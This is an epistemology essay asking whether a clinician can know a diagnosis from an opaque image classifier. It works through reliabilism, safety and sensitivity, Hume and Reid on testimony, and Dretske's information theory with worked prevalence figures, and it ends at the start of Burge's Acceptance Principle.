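# Knowing from sources we do not understand: Dretske, Burge and machine predictions

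## Relying on a source one does not understand

People take many of their beliefs from computer systems that forecast rain, estimate when a train will arrive, mark payments as fraudulent or label medical scans. Often the person who believes the output could not explain how the program produced it, and sometimes the engineers who built the program couldn't either. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, studied sources of this kind long before computers. Most people who trust a compass or a stranger's directions have little idea how the compass works or how the stranger knows the way. Two theories from the late twentieth century are directly relevant to the computer cases. Fred Dretske held that knowledge is belief caused by information, as when a driver reads a fuel gauge. Tyler Burge held that a hearer may accept what others present as true unless there is a stronger reason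 not to.

Suppose a clinician runs a patient's scan through an image classifier, a program trained on many labelled scans to label new ones. The classifier labels the scan as showing a certain disease. The clinician believes this result, and the patient does have the disease, but nobody can explain how the classifier got from the scan to the label. Does the clinician know that the patient has the disease?

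The classifier is a predictor, meaning any computer system that outputs a claim about a case, whether a label, a forecast, a theorem or a sentence. The clinician is its user, the person who forms a belief by relying on the output.

### True belief and the stopped clock

Someone who believes a true report may still not know what it says. Russell wrote in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) that knowledge consists of "certain true beliefs, but not of all of them". His stock example was a stopped clock. Someone who thinks the clock is going happens to look at it at the moment when its hands are right, and so has a true belief about the time without knowing the time.

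Russell had used the same clock example in 1948. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used similar cases to argue against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The person looking at the clock may have excellent reasons for their belief, since the clock has always kept good time, and still be right only by luck. Philosophers call this the Gettier problem. Cambridge University Press' *Knowing what knowing is* (2018) recounts how it has shaped much of epistemology since.

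A classifier can be right by luck, as a stopped clock can. Suppose a fault has frozen its screen on "disease", and the next patient happens to have the disease. The clinician's belief is true and, given the classifier's good record, reasonable, but it is not knowledge. If the clinician does know in the ordinary case, when the classifier is working, the difference must lie in something other than what the clinician sees, because the screen looks the same in both cases.

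### Reliability, safety and sensitivity

The difference may lie in how the belief came about. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization lead to error much of the time, while ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, where a reliable process tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He used "justified" broadly, in a sense close to what other writers call warrant, to cover whatever makes a belief epistemically good, whether or not the believer could give reasons for it. He did not require perfect reliability, and he declined to say how much is enough, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification was vague on this point.

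The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* sets out a simple theory of knowledge that follows the same pattern. On this theory, a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and a reliable process formed the belief. Whether the theory gives the right verdict on the stopped clock depends on how one describes the process, because reading clocks is generally a reliable way of telling the time, but reading this clock today is not.

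The clinician faces a worse form of the same difficulty. The clinician is at once believing what medical software displays, believing this classifier, and believing this classifier about a scan from an unusual machine. Each description may pick out a process with a different rate of true beliefs. Goldman saw this problem, which others later named the generality problem. A process described so narrowly that it happens only once is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. He thought that people ordinarily describe processes broadly, but he had no exact rule.

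Goldman considered someone who infers a claim whenever an infallible Pope asserts it. The process never fails, yet Goldman thought we would not call the resulting beliefs justified. He suggested, as a partial rule, that the relevant processes might have to be neutral about content, so "believe whatever the Pope asserts" would not count as a process. This suggestion would also count against the clinician who believes whatever the classifier predicts, however accurate the classifier is.

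Goldman also confined the process, "with some hesitation", to events inside the believer's nervous system. The classifier is then not part of the process that forms the belief, and its output is just something the clinician sees. If the clinician reasons from the label to the disease using the premise that the classifier is usually right, his theory requires that premise to be justified too. Philosophers who defend reliance on opaque computation have since counted the machine as part of the process.

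Other philosophers have tried to rule out luck directly, by requiring that a belief be sensitive or safe to count as knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains both conditions with Russell's clock, an example in which someone correctly reads noon off a stopped clock. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false. The belief that it is noon is not sensitive, because at five past twelve the clock would still have shown noon. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong in forming it that way. The clock reader's belief is not safe either, because a glance slightly earlier or later would have produced a false belief. Robert Nozick proposed sensitivity in 1981, and Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa are the main defenders of safety.

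Williamson and Pritchard disagree about how much error safety allows. Williamson allows no false belief in any case close to the actual one, while Pritchard allows a few outside the very closest cases. The difference matters for a classifier, which will mislabel some scans. On Williamson's version, a clinician may lack knowledge about one patient because the classifier could easily have mislabelled a single similar patient. It is hard to say which patients are similar in the relevant way when nobody knows which features of a scan the classifier responds to.

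A second clock example is a problem for both conditions. *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* (2015) describes a clock that runs backward at normal speed between four and five in the afternoon. Its owner wakes from a nap at exactly 4:30, the one moment in that hour when the clock is right, and believes that it is 4:30. The belief is sensitive, because if it had been 4:31, the clock would have shown 4:29 and the owner would have falsely believed that it was 4:29. The belief also looks safe, since during that hour the clock shows 4:30 only when it is 4:30. Yet nearly everyone will want to say that the owner was lucky to be right.

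Safety gives the wanted answer, that the owner does not know the time, only if the basis of the belief is the looser fact that the owner looked at the clock, because looking at that clock could easily have led to error. The paper rejects this looser basis because merely looking at a clock gives nobody grounds for believing that it is 4:30 in particular. Pritchard wants a looser basis because of a case in which a calculator shows random results and happens to show the right product. The user could not have believed that product falsely, since a truth of arithmetic could not have been false, but could easily have got a wrong answer instead.

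The clinician's belief has the same two possible bases. If it is based on the screen showing "disease", the only errors that count are those where a healthy patient gets that label. If it is based on having consulted the classifier, every wrong label counts, including those that miss the disease. A classifier may do well by one measure and badly by the other, so whether it is reliable depends on which errors count.

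### Reasons the user could give

Goldman allowed that a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. His example is someone who learned a fact from good evidence but has long forgotten the evidence. Goldman is therefore an externalist about warrant, since he thinks a belief may be warranted by facts the believer cannot find by reflection. Internalists require the believer to have access to what supports the belief.

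The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* contrasts a detective, who ought to be able to cite evidence such as the fingerprints and the motive, with someone who sees a bright screen ahead. Asking the second person for an argument seems too demanding, and small children and animals seem to know such things too, though they could not give an argument. Philosophers disagree about how many beliefs, like the detective's, require reasons that the believer can cite.

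An externalist can say that the clinician knows, provided that the classifier is reliable and the belief came from it in the right way. An internalist will want the clinician to have reasons for trusting the classifier, such as published tests, the hospital's approval, or months of reports that later examinations confirmed. None of these reasons concerns how the classifier works, and reasons for trusting a source are much easier to get than an understanding of it.

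Both sides can accept that a belief can have a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the warrant it would otherwise have. People who have evidence that they took a mind-altering drug should not believe their eyes when they see a three-foot bumblebee, even if the drug had no effect and their eyes are working perfectly. Likewise, if a technician tells the clinician that the classifier has been giving strange labels since Monday, the clinician's continued belief in its labels loses warrant even if the technician is mistaken. An account on which only reliability matters has trouble explaining this, because the technician's remark does not change how reliable the classifier is.

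### Hume and Reid on trusting speakers

Philosophers had a version of this argument about people long before they had it about machines. They use "testimony" for any case in which a speaker presents something as true and a hearer may form a belief from it, including a remark about the weather as well as a statement in court. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that a hearer's trust in witnesses has to rest on having found by experience that people's reports usually agree with the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this view reductionism, because the warrant for believing a speaker reduces to warrant from perception, memory and induction.

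Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764), held that nature gives people a disposition to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity. It is unlimited in children until they encounter lies, and it stays strong in adults. *Reid on Testimony and Perception* (1985) takes his position to be that we should trust testimony unless we have reason to think it untrustworthy, just as we should trust our senses. Derek Brookes, Reid's modern editor, reconstructs an argument behind this position. Anyone who demands proof that a faculty is reliable must use reasoning to assess the proof, and so must trust reasoning without proof. It is then arbitrary to refuse the same trust to the other faculties.

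One objection to Hume is that probably no one has checked enough testimony to justify relying on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes C. A. J. Coady's remark that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, and they believe in both on the word of others. In ordinary conversation, a hearer has no time to test a speaker's competence or honesty. A reductionist can reply that hearers have a good deal of evidence without running tests, for instance about the settings and topics in which people are likely to lie.

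One objection to Reid is that speakers lie and make mistakes. Testimony also depends on what a speaker chooses to say, whereas perception follows natural laws. And the default works best on simple matters that any competent speaker would know and has little motive to misreport, such as the time or the way to the petrol station, which a diagnosis from a scan is not.

Hume's and Reid's positions differ over a new clinician who has no experience of the classifier and no test results for it. Hume's approach gives the clinician no warrant yet to rely on it. Reid's might, if the default of trust extends to predictors, but his defence of the default does not settle whether it does. He paired credulity with a principle of veracity, a natural disposition in speakers to tell the truth. A trained classifier has no such natural disposition, so anyone who wants to extend the default to it needs another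 justification.

### Opacity, and for whom

People can know things through their senses without understanding how the senses work. Reid remarked that someone wholly ignorant of how perception works sees just as clearly as an expert on it. The modern discussion uses vocabulary from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". For a predictor, these are the elements that matter to whether its output is true. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. He thought most processes in computational science were opaque in this stronger sense, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow.

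The weaker condition is very easy to meet, since being unaware of a single relevant element is enough. Vision is therefore opaque to almost everyone who sees. So opacity alone cannot show that the clinician lacks knowledge, unless one is willing to say the same of people looking at trees. Humphreys did not claim that it could. He called it a long-standing question whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, makes opacity depend on whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps soon enough. A clinician with a patient waiting could fail that test even where a research team with a free year would pass it.

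Opacity is relative to a person, so when no one understands the classifier, each person may lack different knowledge. The user may know little about either such programs or the disease. A specialist in the disease knows what its signs look like on a scan but may not know whether the classifier responds to them. The builder knows how the classifier was trained and can inspect every number inside it, but may be unable to explain why it gave a particular scan its label, or to recognize the disease on a scan. In an ordinary large project, people can fill such gaps by pooling what they know, but that does not help in the clinic case because none of them knows why the scan got its label.

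How well people understand a source affects what they believe as well as what they can explain. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is a door beyond any reasonable doubt. Someone who knows the system's limits will interpret the label more cautiously. So the same output can be part of a reliable way of forming beliefs for one person and an unreliable one for another.

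Whether a clinician knows that a patient has a disease is easily confused with two other questions: whether the clinician understands why the patient has it, and whether the clinician acts well in relying on the label. A patient who hears the diagnosis from a good doctor can know it without understanding what caused the disease or how it shows on a scan. A clinician may be right to order a cheap, harmless follow-up test without knowing that the patient has the disease, and may be wrong to begin a dangerous treatment without a second opinion even when the clinician does know.

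Schmidt and Blatt draw a similar line between knowledge and responsible reliance. On a reliabilist view, a person can know something even if nobody is aware that the process behind the belief is reliable, but to rely on the process responsibly, the person needs reasons to think it reliable. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that how reliable a process must be depends on the moral stakes. If that holds for knowledge too, the two are harder to separate, because the clinician might know when the label decides only whether to order a follow-up test, but not when it decides whether to operate. Dretske and Burge wrote about knowledge and the right to believe, so their accounts can help with the first question, whether the clinician knows.

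## Dretske, 1981 to 1983: knowledge as belief caused by information

A driver sees the needle of the fuel gauge near the middle and believes that there is petrol in the tank. Most people would say that the driver knows this, though few drivers could explain what connects the needle to the tank, and hardly any have tested the connection. Dretske set out a theory of knowledge that fits such cases in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarises it as the view that a person knows something when information causes or sustains the person's belief in it. Dretske deliberately left out reasons and evidence. Someone who sees a half-full wine bottle in good light needs no argument to know that there is wine left, and Dretske wanted to allow that a dog or a frog could know things too.

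### What a signal carries

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 and which engineers use to measure how much information a channel transmits. A throw of a fair die has six equally likely outcomes, so it generates log₂ 6 bits of information, or about 2.6. Engineers care mostly about averages over everything a channel might transmit, but Dretske wanted to say what one particular signal carries. He could not use an average for this, because nobody can average the news that a grandmother has had a stroke with the news that a daughter is getting married. He kept the idea that people can learn about a distant condition from a nearby one only to the extent that the nearby one depends on it in some regular way.

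His definition has two clauses. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

For the driver, *s* is the tank, *F* is the condition of having petrol in it, *r* is the position of the needle, and *k* is whatever the driver already knows about the possibilities. The needle has to make it certain that there is petrol, and the driver's prior knowledge must not have made it certain already. Dretske illustrates *k* with chess. In his example, a player already knows that the opponent's knight could have moved to only two squares, because other pieces block the rest. When the player learns that the knight did not move to one of them, the player also learns that it moved to the other. A player without that prior knowledge learns less from the same signal.

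The second clause excludes mathematical theorems from the theory, since they have probability 1 before any signal arrives. Dretske meant the theory only for perceptual knowledge of facts that could have been otherwise. He counted what we learn by reading instruments as perceptual knowledge. We say that a driver stopped because he could see that he was almost out of petrol, although he was looking at a fuel gauge. In the same way, a clinician could see from a screen that a patient has a disease.

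The definition implies that nothing carries the information that *s* is *F* unless *s* is *F*. For Dretske, false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026), which still starts from his account, reports him making the same point about fake diamonds. A classifier that labels a healthy patient's scan "disease" therefore passes on no information about the disease, rather than poor information.

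### Why a coincidence is not enough

When a phone rings, the ring carries the information that someone has dialled its number. It does not carry the information that a phone across town is ringing, even if that phone is ringing too. Dretske extends the point to calls that always coincide. Suppose that, by accident, Ann dials Bob's number whenever Carl dials Dora's. The ringing of Dora's phone still carries no information about Ann, because the match is a fluke and does not change the probability that she is dialling. Likewise, a thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in and not about another room at the same temperature. It would not read 72°F unless its own room were at 72°F, but the other room's temperature does not affect its reading.

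The probabilities in the definition are therefore not observed success rates. A classifier that labelled its first fifty scans correctly by luck would have a perfect record but carry no information. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, notes that Dretske's book explains a probability of 1 as a lawful regularity that rules out the signal when the fact is absent. In 1988 Dretske loosened this, requiring only that some condition, "lawful or otherwise", explain why the correlation persists. The looser version suits a classifier better, because the connection between a shadow on a scan and a disease is a fact about bodies and scanners, and hardly a law of nature.

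A signal can carry information about something that did not cause it, including a future event. Tomorrow's rain cannot affect a barometer today, but the barometer and the coming weather both depend on the present state of the atmosphere, so Dretske says that the barometer depends indirectly on the impending weather. If low pressure always brought rain, a low reading would carry the information that it will rain. In fact, low pressure sometimes brings no rain, so the reading carries information only about the pressure. Dretske contrasts this with someone who correctly describes another person's future from tea leaves. Unless the arrangement of the leaves somehow depends on what that person will do, the success is an accident.

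A program that forecasts rain from measurements of today's atmosphere works like the barometer, because tomorrow's weather develops from that atmosphere. A program that computed its forecasts from last year's lottery numbers would carry no more information about the weather than the tea leaves do, even if its forecasts had often been right.

### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gave three reasons for demanding certainty. One was that a lower threshold, such as a probability of 0.9, could let a signal carry two pieces of information but not their conjunction, which he found unacceptable. In a medical example using his numbers, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that a patient has a fracture and 0.91 probable that the patient has an infection. The signal would carry each piece of information, but it might not carry the information that the patient has both, because the probability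 of both could be well under 0.9 (about 0.83 if they are independent).

Another reason is what he called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy is as good as the original. The principle fails with a threshold of 0.9, because C may make B 0.91 probable and B may make A 0.91 probable while C makes A less than 0.9 probable.

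His last reason concerns knowledge directly. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. The probability of red is 0.94, but nobody can know that the ball is red just from knowing what was in the bag. Dretske asks why we should then suppose that anyone has the information that it is red. Raising the probability does not help, because a large enough lottery will exceed any threshold below 1. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, 999,999 will lose. Each holder of a losing ticket can believe, correctly and with excellent reason, that it will lose, but none of them knows this before the draw.

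Suppes disagreed in *Probability and information*, a commentary published alongside Dretske's summary. He thought it an ordinary fact that a conclusion becomes less certain as it rests on more premises. He also thought that information decays as it passes from one source to another, and that we expect this and allow for it. An estate agent's information about houses for sale is partial and only probable, yet nobody refuses to call it information. No counter in a particle-counting experiment is perfectly efficient, but it would be absurd to say that such experiments convey no information.

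This seems right as a point about the word "information". The decay is also real and can be fast. If a classifier's report lists ten independent findings, each 98% likely to be true, the chance that the whole report is true is about 82%. But neither reply addresses the example of the bag of balls. Suppes himself says that partial information supports beliefs that fall short of strict knowledge, and the clinician was asking about knowledge.

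### What the gauge's user may take for granted

Dretske argued that we can know things by looking at a fuel gauge even though its spring can weaken, the resistance of its wires can change, and someone can tamper with the needle. If every such possibility counted, no reading would make anything certain, but he pointed out that nobody who measures the noise in a channel counts them. Engineers hold some conditions fixed, which he called "channel conditions", and ask how the reading varies with the quantity being measured. He compared this to calling a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. If the wiring and spring are sound, the needle would not stand where it does unless there were petrol in the tank, so the probability that the tank contains petrol, given the reading, is 1 in the sense he meant.

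In epistemology, an irrelevant alternative is a possibility that one may ignore. Whether an alternative is relevant depends on the circumstances. Graham (2000), in *Transferring Knowledge*, gives the example of quail tracks in snow, which ordinarily carry the information that quail are nearby. If the local fraternity has been stamping fake tracks into the snow, a real quail's tracks carry only the information that quail or pranksters are nearby. An improbable alternative can still be relevant. In Dretske's example, someone sees Jimmy come through the door but could not tell him from his twin Johnny. Johnny rarely gets home so early, but as long as it could have been Johnny, the person does not know that it is Jimmy.

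Dretske admitted that deciding what counts as stable enough to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. He thought our ordinary notion of knowledge is arbitrary in the same way, so he did not count this against his theory.

The channel conditions must hold, but the driver does not have to know that they do or understand how the gauge works. Jäger (2004) explains in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure* that Dretske rejected the principle that to know something one must also know that one knows it. A person can see that there is beer in the fridge without having any information about whether their eyesight is reliable just then. So an opaque classifier is at no disadvantage in principle. If the label "disease" carried the information that the patient has the disease, a clinician whose belief was caused by that information would know that the patient has it, even without any test results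 or any idea how the program works.

However, the clinician would have to believe it for that reason. For Dretske, the properties of the signal that carry the information must cause the belief. He imagines a friend who has agreed to signal their arrival with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If this pattern makes the host believe that the friend has come, the host knows it. If any knock would have produced the belief, and someone else might have been knocking, the host does not know it, even though the friend used the agreed pattern.

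The theory can now handle the stopped clock easily. Its hands would stand at noon whatever the time was, so they carry no information about the time. Similarly, a classifier whose screen has frozen on "disease" carries no information about the patient. The clock that runs backward between four and five is a harder case. During that hour it shows 4:30 only at 4:30, and its mechanism guarantees this. By Dretske's definition, the owner who wakes at that moment therefore seems to know the time, though most people consider this luck.

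### The classifier's figures

Suppose that the clinician's classifier correctly labels 95% of the patients who have the disease. Medical statisticians call this figure the test's sensitivity, which has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a belief. Suppose also that it correctly clears 98% of the patients who do not have the disease, which is its specificity. How often a positive label is true then depends on how common the disease is among the patients scanned, its prevalence. For 10,000 patients:

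| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 5,000 |
| Correct "disease" labels | 190 | 4,750 |
| Healthy patients | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| False "disease" labels | 196 | 100 |
| Share of "disease" labels that are true | 190 of 386, about 49% | 4,750 of 4,850, about 98% |

The program is the same in both columns. When the disease is rare, there are so many healthy patients that most positive labels are false, even with a 2% false alarm rate. Nearly every positive label is true when half the patients are ill.

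Neither probability is 1, so on Dretske's definition neither label carries the information that the patient has the disease. A clinician who believes the label at 50% prevalence is like someone who bets on drawing red from a bag of 98 red balls and 2 white ones. The clinician is in a better position than the person with Dretske's bag, but still does not know that the patient has the disease. Negative labels don't give knowledge either. At 2% prevalence, a patient with a negative label is healthy with a probability of about 99.9%, but the clinician does not know this patient is healthy, just as someone holding a lottery ticket does not know it will lose.

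If *p* is prevalence, *a* is sensitivity and *f* is the rate of false alarms among healthy patients, the share of positive labels that are true is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The definition would require this share to be 1, which happens only if *f* is zero or *p* is 1. If *p* is 1, everyone has the disease, and a clinician who knew that would learn nothing from the scan. In every other case, the false-alarm rate must be zero. A classifier that missed half of all cases but could not raise a false alarm would meet the requirement with every positive label. At 2% prevalence, a classifier with about one false alarm for every 5,000 healthy patients would fail it, even though about 99% of its positive labels would be true.

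### Could the label still carry the information?

Holding channel conditions fixed brought the fuel gauge up to probability 1, but holding similar conditions fixed in a clinic does not do the same for the classifier. A misaligned scanner, a file that belongs to another patient and a frozen screen all look like channel failures, so a defender of Dretske can set them aside, as with the gauge's spring. The 2% rate of false alarms, however, is the rate when the scanner, the file and the screen are all in order, so it is part of the classifier's normal operation.

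Dretske asked that channel conditions be "fixed, stable, enduring conditions" against which to judge how other things vary. Whether a scan misleads the classifier varies from one patient to the next, so it cannot be a channel condition. Stipulating that this scan is not one the classifier gets wrong would make the probability 1, but only by assuming the answer. One could equally hold fixed that the hand in the bag does not close on a white ball, and the draw would then carry the information that the ball is red.

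Scarantino argues that a doorbell's ring does not guarantee a visitor, even if intact wiring and the absence of a demon who presses the button count as channel conditions, because children who ring and run away are common enough. Suppes had the same worry about gauges. Dretske wrote in his book that no one hesitates to say that a boiler attendant who consults the pressure gauge knows what the pressure is. Suppes answered that since the eighteenth century scientists have built a theory of errors that persist whatever one does to remove them, and whose causes nobody can identify. An instrument can make such errors without malfunctioning.

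Suppes did not consider that the attendant can still know that the pressure lies within a certain range, if the gauge's ordinary errors are too small to put the true pressure outside it. A label that is either right or wrong has no such range. The nearest equivalent is that the patient has either this disease or one of the other conditions that get the same label. The clinician may well be able to know this, but it is less specific than the diagnosis.

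A more promising idea is to narrow the class of cases. Scanning only patients with symptoms might raise the prevalence from 2% to 50%, which would raise the share of positive labels that are correct from 49% to 98%, still short of 100%. But perhaps the classifier works in a way that guarantees it makes false alarms only on certain scans, such as those that show old scars. Then a positive label on a scan without scars might seem to carry the information, even if nobody has discovered which scans produce the false alarms.

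It would be hard to show that such a class exists. A classifier that raised false alarms on one healthy scan in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 of them, so a clean record on a few hundred scans does not establish a guarantee. The generality problem also returns, since one could choose the class to suit the verdict. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, describes a similar difficulty for Ruth Millikan, who held that a sign can carry information within a limited region where it correlates well enough with what it signifies. A footprint that very probably comes from a quail in one forest is a poor sign of quail in another where pheasants leave prints that look the same. Trouble over which cases to count was among Millikan's reasons for moving away from this view.

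Even a genuinely error-free class of scans would not be enough by itself. The signal that reaches the clinician is the word "disease" on a screen, and the classifier shows the same word for scans with and without scars. Unless the clinician also knows that this scan shows no scars, the label does not rule out the usual kind of false alarm.

Instead of requiring certainty about the disease, one could say that the content of an imperfect signal is that something is *probably* so, a view Stegmann attributes to Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini. At 50% prevalence, the clinician could then know from a positive label that the patient very probably has the disease. At 2% prevalence, the same label would not carry even that information, because a patient who receives it is slightly more likely to be healthy than ill. A clinician who moves between the two hospitals would therefore have to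 take account of the change in prevalence to read the label correctly. If the program itself displays a probability, somebody has to check whether its figures match what happens to patients.

Scarantino later proposed that a signal carries information about a condition whenever it changes that condition's probability, and measured the amount as log₂ of the ratio of the new probability to the old. By this measure, the positive label carries about 4.6 bits about the disease at 2% prevalence, where it raises the probability from 2% to 49%, and just under 1 bit at 50% prevalence. The label therefore carries more information at 2% prevalence, where the clinician has less reason to believe it. This is a sensible measure of how much the clinician has learned, but it cannot settle whether the clinician knows that the patient is ill, and Scarantino acknowledges that his kind of information need not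 yield knowledge. Under this weaker notion of information, the classifier's label still counts as a signal, but we lose Dretske's explanation of why believing a signal amounts to knowing.

### George's wine

If the same output can follow from different states of the source, some of what the source has registered does not reach the user. This can happen even when the source is a person who knows the answer. *A Cognitive Cul-de-Sac* (Dretske 1982) describes such a person, in a case reprinted in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman 2019). George is especially fond of wines from the Médoc, a district of Bordeaux. When he tastes a Médoc, he always correctly identifies it as a Médoc and as a Bordeaux. He is just as good at recognising a Chianti and never confuses the two. But he thinks that Chianti is also a Bordeaux. He has never studied the labels closely, and has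 a vague idea that Tuscany is a wine-growing region in southern Bordeaux. He drinks a Médoc at a dinner party, and the next day he tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux.

George knows that he drank a Bordeaux, because he recognised the wine by its taste and knows where the Médoc is. His mistake about Tuscany does not take this knowledge away, just as someone who wrongly thinks that New York is in New England can still know that Vermont is. George's friend believes him, and is right that the wine was a Bordeaux, but does not know it, because George would have said the same thing if the wine had been a Chianti.

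In Graham's version the host was serving both wines, and the friend is called Michael. George's words carry only the information that the wine was a Bordeaux or a Chianti. George could rule out Chianti by taste, but Michael cannot rule it out from the word "Bordeaux". Small changes to the story would let Michael know that the wine was a Bordeaux. He could learn this from George's remark if he already knew that there was no Chianti at the party. He could also learn it if George had said "Médoc", a word George uses only of Médocs, and Michael knew where the Médoc is.

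Coady objected that George's evidence is no better than Michael's. If we describe Michael's evidence abstractly, as George's remark that some wine was a Bordeaux, we should describe George's just as abstractly, as a taste that he takes to belong to a kind of Bordeaux. On that description, George could have had the same evidence while drinking a Chianti. Graham answers that George has no such general taste to go on. George classes Médoc and Chianti together because of a false belief about geography, but they taste different to him. The example depends on that difference, and Coady's description omits it.

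Coady also suggested that a speaker needs competence in the subject, as well as knowledge, to pass knowledge on. Graham replies that George is competent in the ordinary sense. He might know almost everything else about European wine, and a court would accept him as an expert witness. If "competent" means that a speaker's statement on this point guarantees its truth, then Coady has brought in Dretske's condition under another name. The example seems to me to show that what a hearer can learn depends on what the speaker's words depend on, and that the speaker's knowledge does not determine this.

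Dretske's gullible man is a similar case. He believes anything he hears, including that there are three elephants in someone's backyard. When he sees elephants there, he knows they are there, but nobody else can learn this from what he says, because he would have said the same if he had only heard a rumour.

The same holds for predictors. Suppose one pattern of numbers inside the classifier responds only to the disease and another responds to harmless scars, and the program shows "disease" for both. Even if the first pattern is never wrong, the clinician learns only that the patient has the disease or a scar. The clinician would learn more if the program displayed which pattern it had found, even if it became no better at detecting either condition. Philosophers have since described other ways a speaker's knowledge can fail to reach a hearer, some of them due to the hearer's surroundings.

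### Deducing that the source is right

If the clinician knows from the label that the patient has the disease, it follows that the label is not a false alarm. *Is Knowledge Closed under Known Entailment?* (2014) describes the closure principle, roughly, as the claim that someone who knows one thing, and knows that its truth guarantees another, can come to know the other by competent deduction. On this principle, the clinician can come to know that the label is not a false alarm simply by deducing it. But then a clinician could go through a hundred patients, deduce each time that the label was correct, and conclude that the classifier has a perfect record without checking any of the diagnoses.

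Dretske rejected closure. He held that a visitor to a zoo can know that an animal is a zebra without knowing that it is not a painted mule, and that someone can see that there are cookies in a jar without being able to see that there is an external world. Jäger argues that this conflicts with Dretske's own definition of information. If the animal's look makes it certain that the animal is a zebra, it makes it certain that the animal is not a painted mule, because the logical consequences of anything certain are certain too. The definition also requires that it was not already certain that the animal is not a painted mule. Jäger thinks Dretske must grant this, since Dretske agrees with the sceptic that we cannot know such possibilities to be false. The animal's look then carries the information that it is not a painted mule, so a visitor who deduces this has a belief caused by that information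 and, by Dretske's theory, knows it.

Baumann (2006), in *Information, Closure, and Knowledge*, replies that Jäger is wrong about the prior probability. Our inability to know something does not show that its probability is below 1. We might be unable to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, an old claim about prime numbers, is true, and nothing would follow about its probability. Baumann adds that a person's ordinary background knowledge already entails that the sceptic's stories are false. Their falsehood therefore has probability 1 before the signal arrives. The signal cannot raise that probability, so by the second clause it does not carry the information that the stories are false.

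For a false alarm, Baumann's result follows from the definition alone. If the label makes the disease certain, given what the clinician already knows, then the probability of this label appearing for a healthy patient was already zero, and the label could not lower it. So the clinician cannot use the labels to certify the classifier, which is a welcome result. But it is strange that the clinician knows that the patient is ill and sees that the label must therefore be right, yet does not know that it is right. Jäger reports that Dretske at first agreed with his criticism and hoped to repair the theory. Dretske later accepted that Baumann's reply was technically correct but thought that it gave him little help in answering the sceptic.

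### Whether justification can be left out

*Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) grants that the framework is attractive but argues that it does not give an adequate account of knowledge. It also argues that there seems to be no way to tighten the framework without bringing back some theory of justification, which Dretske had set out to avoid.

Defeaters raise a difficulty for Dretske's definition. If a trusted mechanic mistakenly warns a driver that the fuel gauge has been sticking, and the driver ignores the warning, the needle still carries the information and still causes the belief, so by the definition the driver still knows. Dretske could reply that the warning makes a sticking needle a relevant alternative, but this would fit badly with his criticism, recounted by Jäger, of philosophers who hold that a person can lose knowledge merely because someone has raised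 a doubt.

Graham adds a justification requirement to Dretske's. On his view, a hearer comes to know something from a speaker if the hearer's understanding of what the speaker said carries the information and the hearer is justified in believing it. The justification requirement would let the mechanic's warning count against the driver. Graham does not say what this justification consists in, though he thinks requiring hearers to know that their source is reliable would be too demanding.

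## Burge, 1993 to 2013: the right to accept what others say

Graham left open what gives a hearer the right to believe a speaker, and Burge's work offers an answer. Suppose a stranger mentions that she grew up in Spokane, and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. The hearer has no evidence about whether she is honest. Graham uses a conversation like this in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016) to ask whether the hearer may simply believe her. Burge had answered yes in *Content Preservation* (1993). According to his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept what is presented as true and is intelligible to them, unless there are stronger reasons not to. People present things as true when they assert, report or certify them, but not when they guess or suggest them.

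The principle puts Burge on Reid's side against Hume. Like Reid, he appealed to children, who instinctively accept what adults tell them and usually have no reason to do otherwise. He granted that adults often go far beyond this default when they decide whether to rely on a source, and wondered, with some exaggeration, whether it could settle the question "for anyone over the age of eleven". He meant the principle as a starting point for reasoning, but a hearer does not use it as a premise and need never have thought of it.

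### Warrant without reasons

Burge divides warrants into justifications, which work through reasons, and entitlements, which do not. In 1993 he distinguished them by access. Justifications involve reasons that people "have and have access to", but a person may have an entitlement without understanding it or being able to discover it by reflection. Small children, for example, are entitled to trust their eyes.

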